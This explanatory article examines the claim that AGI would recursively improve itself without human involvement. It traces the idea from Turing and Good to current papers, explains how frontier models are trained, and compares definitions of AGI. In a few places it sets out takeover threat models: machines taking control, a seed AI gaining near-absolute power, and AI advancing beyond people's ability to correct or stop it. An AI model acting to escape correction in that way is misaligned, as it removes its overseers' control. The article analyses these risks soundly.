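# Artificial General Intelligence and the Claim That It Would Improve Itself Without Human Intervention

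## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, though researchers and companies disagree about the exact threshold. Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Many forecasts and warnings combine these two ideas in the claim that once AGI exists, it will take over the work of improving AI and keep building better successors without human intervention. People who make this claim usually expect the process to end in superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

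The claim contains six steps:

1. People can build AGI.
2. AGI could do AI research and development (AI R&D), meaning all the work of making better AI: ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs, evaluation and hardware.
3. That research would yield better AI, and not just a pile of failed experiments.
4. The cycle could run without people, each improved system starting on its successor with no human labour or decision in between.
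5. The cycle would speed up instead of fading.
6. The gravest risk from AI begins here, because AI would be advancing faster than people could understand, correct or stop it.

One can accept some of these steps and reject others. A system that wrote excellent code but failed at most office work might do AI research without being AGI. A cycle with no people in it could still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last. The fourth step concerns only what is possible, so a company or legislature might still require human approval at every round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists enforced pauses and monthly limits on capability growth among the available restrictions.

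Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about arguments for AI catastrophe in general: evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. The arithmetic of a chain is also unforgiving. Someone who gives each of the six steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about 26 percent. (That is not the same as a 26 percent chance of trouble. AI progress could accelerate a great deal while people still did part of the work.)

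### Where the claim comes from

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), dates the more specific idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, who named it in 1965.

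*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an intermediate version of the argument. Good reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

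The classic statement of the claim is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human and could design machines better than itself. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

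This argument has two unstated steps. The first is that people built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people ought to be able to improve on it. The second, which Ord makes explicit, is that the process repeats, with one AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

The inference from the definition to superior design skill is hard to fault, because the definition already includes that skill. The rest of the argument is looser. Good compared the machine with any single human, but large organisations with enormous stocks of chips build today's AI, and a machine could outperform the cleverest engineer without outperforming the whole organisation. The premises also don't fix the size of each improvement. If one round makes a system 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, and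 so on, halving each time, the system improves forever but never gets even 22 percent above its starting point. Ruling out this kind of self-improvement without an explosion takes evidence about the size and timing of the gains.

Good's argument begins with a machine far above human level, while the modern claim begins with AGI or something short of it. Good estimated what it would take to get from human level to ultraintelligence in reply to the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though he gave no derivation for that figure.

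Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he guessed rather well that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by positive and negative reinforcement. He was also hopeful about the result. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and only later raises the possibility of its making the human race redundant.

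The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came a generation later. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to build AI that is safe for humans, to define a "seed AI", an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Ord credits the term to Yudkowsky's work of that year. "Recursive" means that the system improves its own ability to improve, which an ordinary learning program does not do. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, a single seed AI modifies itself, becomes superintelligent in an extremely rapid takeoff, and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power.

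The term "recursive self-improvement" has since been used more broadly. Ord applies it whether people do almost all of the work or none of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and whether the gains grow explosively or soon die out. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some AI companies count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. Companies can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun even when they agree about what AI is doing.

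The argument now circulates in a less dramatic form than Yudkowsky's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This enlarged workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The loop doesn't require a machine to rewrite itself, and it can start without AGI. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, is mainly concerned with a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone. Developers can use better software in research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually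 require years of manufacturing and construction.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Engineers write the program and the training procedure, but the training procedure sets the weights. Nobody can tell what the model will do simply by reading the weights.

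Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this process through trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts, programming conventions and some patterns of reasoning, so the network learns these too. A frontier training run can last three months or more, as Chan and colleagues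 note.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and post-training makes it much more useful. Developers usually show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Chan and colleagues observe that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on automatic checks, because they let a model learn from its own attempts when human-written material runs short. Parts of AI research can also be checked automatically. For example, an agent can change some training code and measure whether training gets faster.

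Once training ends, the developer runs the model, a stage also known as inference. The model produces one token at a time, adding each to its input before producing the next. It can write out long stretches of reasoning before it answers, which takes more computation and often gives a better answer. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, however long the model works on a problem, so any lasting improvement has to come from further training or from the software around the model.

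That surrounding software is called the scaffold, or harness. It gives the model instructions, a memory and tools such as a code editor and a command line. A model set up in this way to carry out multi-step tasks is called an agent. The scaffold passes the model a task. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. An agent can also hand parts of a task to other agents.

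All of this consumes compute, the computing power used to train AI models, run them and test ideas. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token if the network uses all of its parameters on every token. Training 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which leaves fewer chips for training runs and customers.

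The chips that train a model can also run a great many copies of it, so automated research might take place on a much larger scale than human research. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched experts at AI R&D and cost about as much to run as current systems, a single frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies employ thousands. It is unclear whether millions of researchers could accomplish much if the compute available for experiments did not grow to match.

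Self-improvement in a system built like this is rather different from a program rewriting its own source code. An agent can edit its scaffold and benefit immediately. It can prepare tasks and graders for another round of post-training, which changes the weights of an existing model. It can also work on the code and data for the next pretraining run, which would benefit a new model months later.

### The jobs that make up AI research

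"AI research" covers a range of quite different jobs. Suppose a team suspects that its next model would reason better if the pretraining data contained fewer near-duplicate web pages. To find out, and then to make use of the answer, people (or AI systems) have to do roughly the following:

- Choose the question. The team could test dozens of other ideas with the same chips and the same weeks.
- Design the experiment: how large the test models should be, what to hold constant, what to measure, and how many repeats it takes to tell an effect from luck.
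- Write the code, including the duplicate filter, the training program and the low-level routines that keep the chips busy.
- Prepare the data. For post-training, this extends to building practice tasks and the graders that score them.
- Run the experiment, which means launching jobs, tracing crashes, and catching the bugs that produce no crash, only a wrong number.
- Interpret the outcome. Did the filter cause the gain, and will a gain in a small model survive in one a thousand times larger?
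- Carry out the full training run, combining this change with many others, and analyse it as it goes. If the loss suddenly jumps, someone has to find out why and decide whether to restart from an earlier point.
- Evaluate the finished model for ability, reliability and safety.
- Manage the whole effort, above all by dividing compute among teams that each want more of it.

Hardware adds the design of chips and the construction of data centres, which move at the pace of factories and building sites.

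A test suite can reject bad code within minutes, but a team may spend months on a poorly chosen question before noticing the mistake. Progress in automating coding is therefore weak evidence of progress in automating the choice of questions. Even so, Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI R&D before most other work because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it would bring a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

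By late 2026 this has become a practical question, because AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues also judge that these systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI R&D within a few years. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and that Anthropic had described how its model Claude was helping to develop its own successor. The same month, several industry leaders joined a call to slow AI development.

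## What "artificial general intelligence" means

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, but hardly anyone noticed. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Around 2001, Shane Legg independently came up with the same phrase when he and other researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. At the time, "artificial intelligence" could mean a chess program or a spam filter. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on disputes over the term, a stranger later joined the group's online discussions and said he had used the phrase first.

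"General" here means broad, but the term doesn't specify how broad a system's abilities must be, how well it must perform, or whom it should be compared with. OpenAI, two groups at Google DeepMind, a large team of academics and the AI researcher François Chollet have answered these questions differently, partly because they wanted definitions for different purposes.

### Economic value

In its charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is a high bar, since the systems must outperform people with little supervision. The definition is also vague, because "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and it is unclear whether physical work counts.

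The vagueness of the term "AGI" mattered because it had legal consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the term became part of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, its largest early backer. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Under a later agreement, which reporters uncovered in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

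None of this is still in force. Under the terms of 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agrees. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level idea.

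A profit test is a strange way to detect general intelligence, because a narrow product can be very profitable, as the iPhone was. The charter's own wording has a subtler problem, because economic value usually appears only after deployment, and laws or customers' habits could keep a capable system out of use for years.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, tried to give researchers and policymakers a common scale. The group, which works at Google DeepMind and includes Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should concern what a system can do, and not how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it. Consciousness is therefore not a requirement, and neither is a body. The group's scale separates performance from breadth, and has five levels of performance above "no AI":

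- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional, originally called Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

At every level except the lowest, a system is compared with people who have the skill in question. Its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, and its chemistry presumably with that of chemists.

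A system's breadth is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. They consider Competent AGI the best match for most older definitions, and place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional.

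Autonomy has a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent. A company could build AGI and still use it only as a consultant, so under this scheme the arrival of AGI would not by itself mean that any AI was running without people.

There is no test for AGI. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark and no pass mark, though they guessed that the necessary share of tasks would be very high but below 100 percent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also found the split between narrow and general too crude and replaced it with graded levels of generality. Google DeepMind returned to the measurement problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. It proposes testing each faculty with unpublished tasks, comparing the results with those of people, and reporting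 a profile across the faculties instead of a single verdict. Existing tests cover some of these faculties badly, including learning and metacognition.

### Human mental tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims to supply a pass mark. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by analysing which test scores rise and fall together across people. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a weight of 10 percent, and adapted tests designed for people. The tasks are often simple, such as recalling the gist of a story after a delay or answering "Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread?" The AGI score is the sum across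 the ten abilities, and 100 percent counts as AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
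| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither could retain new information from one interaction to the next, so users had to explain everything again each time. Developers get around this by giving a model huge documents or letting it search a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds hide the weakness more than they fix it.

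They have published no official score for any later model. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relies on the original scores. The 57 percent score therefore measures a model from 2025 and is weak evidence about the most advanced models at the end of 2026.

The total also depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Adding them lets strong mathematics make up for absent memory, while multiplying them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could reach 90 percent with no long-term memory storage and still have something like amnesia. They recommend publishing all the individual scores alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, points out that it is also unclear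 whether a system must act on its own initiative or need only perform well when prompted.

### Learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can produce high skill at almost any task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else. Chollet instead defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure has to account for priors (what the system knew at the start), experience (how much practice it has had) and generalisation difficulty (how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before). If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

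ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, uses this to define AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". The first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves, and plan.

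eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* describes a squared penalty on ARC-AGI-3 for taking more actions than a person. If a person needs *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 100 percent. When a person takes 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

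At launch, every frontier model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent, although it had reached 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with a plain scaffold that let it keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. It also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. By 20 November, the ARC Prize results page showed 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models lag far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

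That is a large rise for eight months, and it surprised the people who built the test. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It still does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are small and closed and follow fixed rules. The test also does not fully match Chollet's definition. Counting actions measures the experience a model uses inside the game but leaves out the trillions of tokens of text it trained on beforehand, and Chollet's definition requires some allowance for those.

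Even a perfect measure of learning efficiency might not capture everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all intelligence is.

### A point on the way to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, defines AGI only roughly because its subject is what happens after AGI. It treats AGI as a system about as intelligent as a single person, with median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Competent AGI on the earlier scale. The match isn't exact, because the earlier scale compares systems with people skilled at the task, which sets a much higher standard for specialised work. The median adult, for example, could not begin a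 proof in topology, whereas the median topologist proves theorems for a living.

Genewein and colleagues see AGI as one region on a continuum, which they ground in a formula by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, another of the paper's authors. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every task environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments count for more, because each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can compute this score, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Its use is conceptual: it gives a meaning to "more intelligent" that has no special place for humans, and it has a theoretical maximum.

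Under this definition, a superintelligent system must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and take perhaps a tenth of the time. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology so that they can't raise the human standard by using AI.

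Other definitions of superintelligence are less demanding. Morris and colleagues require a general system to outperform every individual human. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, require it to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The difference is large, because outperforming each individual physicist is much easier than outperforming the physics profession as a whole.

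### Three test cases

The table applies each definition of AGI to three imaginary systems. The first proves famous theorems but cannot learn on the job. The second does most office work well but no original research. The third is a large team of specialist AI agents that together can handle almost anything.

| Definition | Theorem prover that cannot learn | Office worker that does no research | Team of specialists |
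|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No; mathematics is a tiny part of paid work | Probably, if it beats people and physical work does not count | Yes, if the team outperforms people at most work |
| Morris and colleagues (Competent AGI) | No; learning new skills is a prerequisite | Probably, if it can also learn new tasks | Unclear, leaning towards yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No; it can score 90% at most | Unclear; the tests do not measure office work or research | Unclear, leaning towards no |
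| Chollet and ARC Prize | No, though it might pass the ARC tests | Unclear; it depends on how much training each job took | Only if the team can learn skills that no member has |
| Genewein and colleagues | Probably not | Probably; the median person does no original research either | Probably |

The theorem prover fails every test, even though it resembles the systems that have recently impressed people most. But the results depend heavily on what "learn" means. Astra can master an unfamiliar game within minutes and write its own compact notation for it, but according to Huxiu it cannot carry that notation over to the next task. An ARC test requires learning to last only until the end of the game, while the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues require the system to retain what it has learned.

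The AI office worker would probably count as AGI under three of the definitions, but it could not do the research that the claim about self-improvement depends on.

A team of agents is the hardest case to classify, because most definitions refer to "a system" without explaining where one system ends and another begins. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Morris and colleagues don't discuss teams of agents, but they list Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that passes small tasks to a crowd of human workers, as an example of a general system without AI. If a crowd behind a website can be one general system, it is hard to see why a crowd of AI agents could not be. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be more skeptical, because they object to using one component's strength to make up for another's weakness.

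AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a case in which an internal OpenAI model produced a proof on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The society, an association of AGI researchers, does not credit Astra with the discovery, because another system made it. That seems right for rating a single product, but the combined ability of all an AI company's systems is a more useful measure of what the company can do without people.

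### Whether AGI is already here

Brockman greeted Astra's release on 3 September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era", and later said, "for me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition or a test.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made a more careful argument for the same conclusion three years earlier, in 2023. They wrote that the language models of the day were already AGI, because the "G" stands for "general" and those models were general. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in Scientific American, Agüera y Arcas says that predicting the next word is unlike other narrow tasks because, with the knowledge a model gains from it, there is no clear limit to what one can then ask the model to do. He thinks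 people have confused generality with level of intelligence. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow.

Morris and colleagues answered this argument. They agree that generality is essential but also want a minimum level of performance, because a model that attempts mathematics but is often wrong does not really have that ability. This reply was strong in 2023 but is weaker now in mathematics, where Astra scores 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. It still applies to ordinary work. The AGI Society lists scores for Astra of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which imitates office workflows. Reliability is a related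 weakness. Huxiu reports that the length of task Astra can complete alone falls from 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate to 70 minutes at 80 percent. It also describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

Some other objections set the bar oddly high. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could do himself. But a system that can do whatever an AI researcher can do, and do it faster, would easily outperform the median human. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human mind and would learn better from far less reading. Such a system would be more efficient than people, while ARC Prize asks only for one that is equally efficient. Huxiu's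 article argues that achieving AGI would end the disagreement over whether it exists, so the continuing disagreement is evidence that nobody has achieved it. But people who use different definitions can keep disagreeing even after they have all seen the same machine do the same things.

Present models therefore count as AGI if breadth alone is enough. They could plausibly count as Competent AGI too, though nobody can settle that without the missing benchmark. There is less evidence that they meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, given their scores on office work. The measure proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues requires mastery of all ten abilities, which nobody has shown in any model.

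### Whether to drop the term

Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an extremely ill-defined term and came close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing, according to Wu Jiangfeng's Huxiu article *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for giving up the term, at least in policy. AI systems are excellent at some things and poor at others, and their abilities will not all arrive together, so there will be no clear moment when AGI is reached. A system might threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it could not fold clothes. The paper advises governments to track particular dangerous abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research.

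One reply is that vagueness calls for a better definition. Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published his measure of AGI in *A Definition of AGI* seven months later. The two positions are more compatible than they might seem, because the later paper also defines several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Recursive AI" can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and produce markedly more advanced systems without human input. "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Morris and colleagues argue instead that a scale with several levels is more useful than banning the term, because it already appears in companies' goals, in predictions and in discussions of extreme risk.

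The critics have the stronger argument when it comes to self-improvement. Someone who wants to know when AI could take over AI research should measure how well it does that research, because a verdict on general intelligence is at best indirect evidence. The term is still useful for questions about the full range of work AI can do, such as how much people would still have to do themselves.

### What the choice of definition does to a forecast

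All five definitions compare machines with people, require ability across many kinds of task, and do not require consciousness. They differ on which people set the standard, whether the system must match or beat them, and how much a single serious weakness should count. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of halting the race to AGI, divides AGI into weak, partial and full versions because definitions vary so widely. These versions range from average human performance to expert performance or better at roughly all intellectual tasks.

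Three people could therefore agree about every past and future AI system and still give different dates for AGI. Someone who follows Agüera y Arcas would say it arrived in 2023 or earlier, someone who follows Brockman would date it to September 2026, and someone who requires a full score on the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues would say it has not arrived yet. If a survey asked all three when they expect AGI without defining it, the differences between their definitions would look like uncertainty about technology.

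The definition also changes the expected gap between AGI and superintelligence. Under a strict definition, AGI arrives only when the weakest necessary ability reaches human level, and by then most of the others may be far above it. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. A stricter definition therefore dates AGI later and shortens the wait for superintelligence, even if the same machines are built at the same times. A forecast that superintelligence will follow AGI "within two years" could be bold or cautious, depending on the forecaster's definition of AGI.

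## Whether general intelligence is needed, or enough, to automate AI research

AI systems could automate AI research while still falling short of AGI, or AGI could arrive and be mediocre at AI research. The usual version of the claim assumes instead that AGI arrives first and then automates AI research.

### Automating AI research without AGI

Researchers call AI that automates AI research ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) take the acronym from earlier work by Daniel Eth, who used it only for AI that could "substitute for any remote R&D workers" at leading AI companies. For their interviews, they broadened it to include any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. Today's systems meet this broader definition, since they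 write most of the code at the companies that build them, but nobody has shown that any system meets Eth's.

ASARA is measured against the work of an AI company, and AGI against the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A system could therefore be an excellent AI researcher and know almost nothing about medicine, law or music. Conversely, the imaginary AI office worker of the previous section is probably AGI but not an AI researcher.

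Chan and colleagues give four reasons to expect early automation of AI research, the simplest being that the work is digital. An agent can test a new training method itself, but to test a drug it has to wait for cells, animals or patients to respond.

Success is also often measurable. *autoresearch*, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, relies on this. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent edits a training script, evaluates the result, keeps the change only if it helped, and repeats. This loop doesn't require general intelligence. Other groups have built versions for post-training, for running models more cheaply and for finding attacks on them. But most of this work measures progress within one research problem, which leaves open whether an agent gets better at research by doing it.

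Automating AI research would also save money. One former frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Researchers in China are studying self-improving AI partly to contain rising development costs, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* Finally, AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff work, which makes AI research easier for them to automate than, say, insurance.

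Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them described a path on which AI first masters programming and then gradually becomes able to do research. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the participants from frontier companies were more likely than the academics to see a clear path.

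That quotation also contains the weakest part of the argument, because coding is only one of the jobs in AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and give much less evidence of how well AI can generate research ideas or decide which to pursue. An AI that met Eth's strict definition would have to do all the other jobs as well, including dividing compute between rival teams. It is hard to imagine a system that could do all this but fail at most office work. Full automation of AI research might therefore require something close to AGI, at least in reasoning, learning and judgement.

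Partially automating AI research doesn't require general intelligence, and it is enough to start a feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AI that selects or writes better training data for the next model, which they think is plausibly happening already. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence that agents cannot yet conduct such research on their own, but notes that faster AI progress may not depend on automating it in full. It is much less certain whether people can leave the process altogether before something like AGI exists.

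### Why AGI might not be enough

Under some definitions, AGI need only match an average person, and the average person cannot do AI research. Even the average AI researcher would probably struggle to get a job at a frontier AI company. Other definitions require competence at "most" tasks, but AI research could easily be among the exceptions.

Defenders of the claim have two replies. One is that a general system could learn to do AI research, as people do. A company would have to train only one such system, because it could then copy the trained weights. This reply is strong if AGI means a system that can learn whatever people can learn, but weaker if it means a system with average human talent, since many people would not become frontier researchers however long they studied.

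The other reply appeals to numbers. Chan and colleagues reach their estimate of millions of AI researchers by dividing the tokens that a developer can generate in a day by the tokens that an AI system needs for one day of a researcher's work. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

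10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of ten times in either direction gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. These workers would not sleep, and many could work faster than people.

The calculation assumes that each copy is already an expert, so it cannot show that average copies would be good enough. That depends on how far quantity can make up for quality. Many weak researchers can replace a strong one if each has some chance of solving the problem, their attempts are independent, and anyone can recognise a correct solution. For example, if each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 5,000 attempts, it is more than 99 percent.

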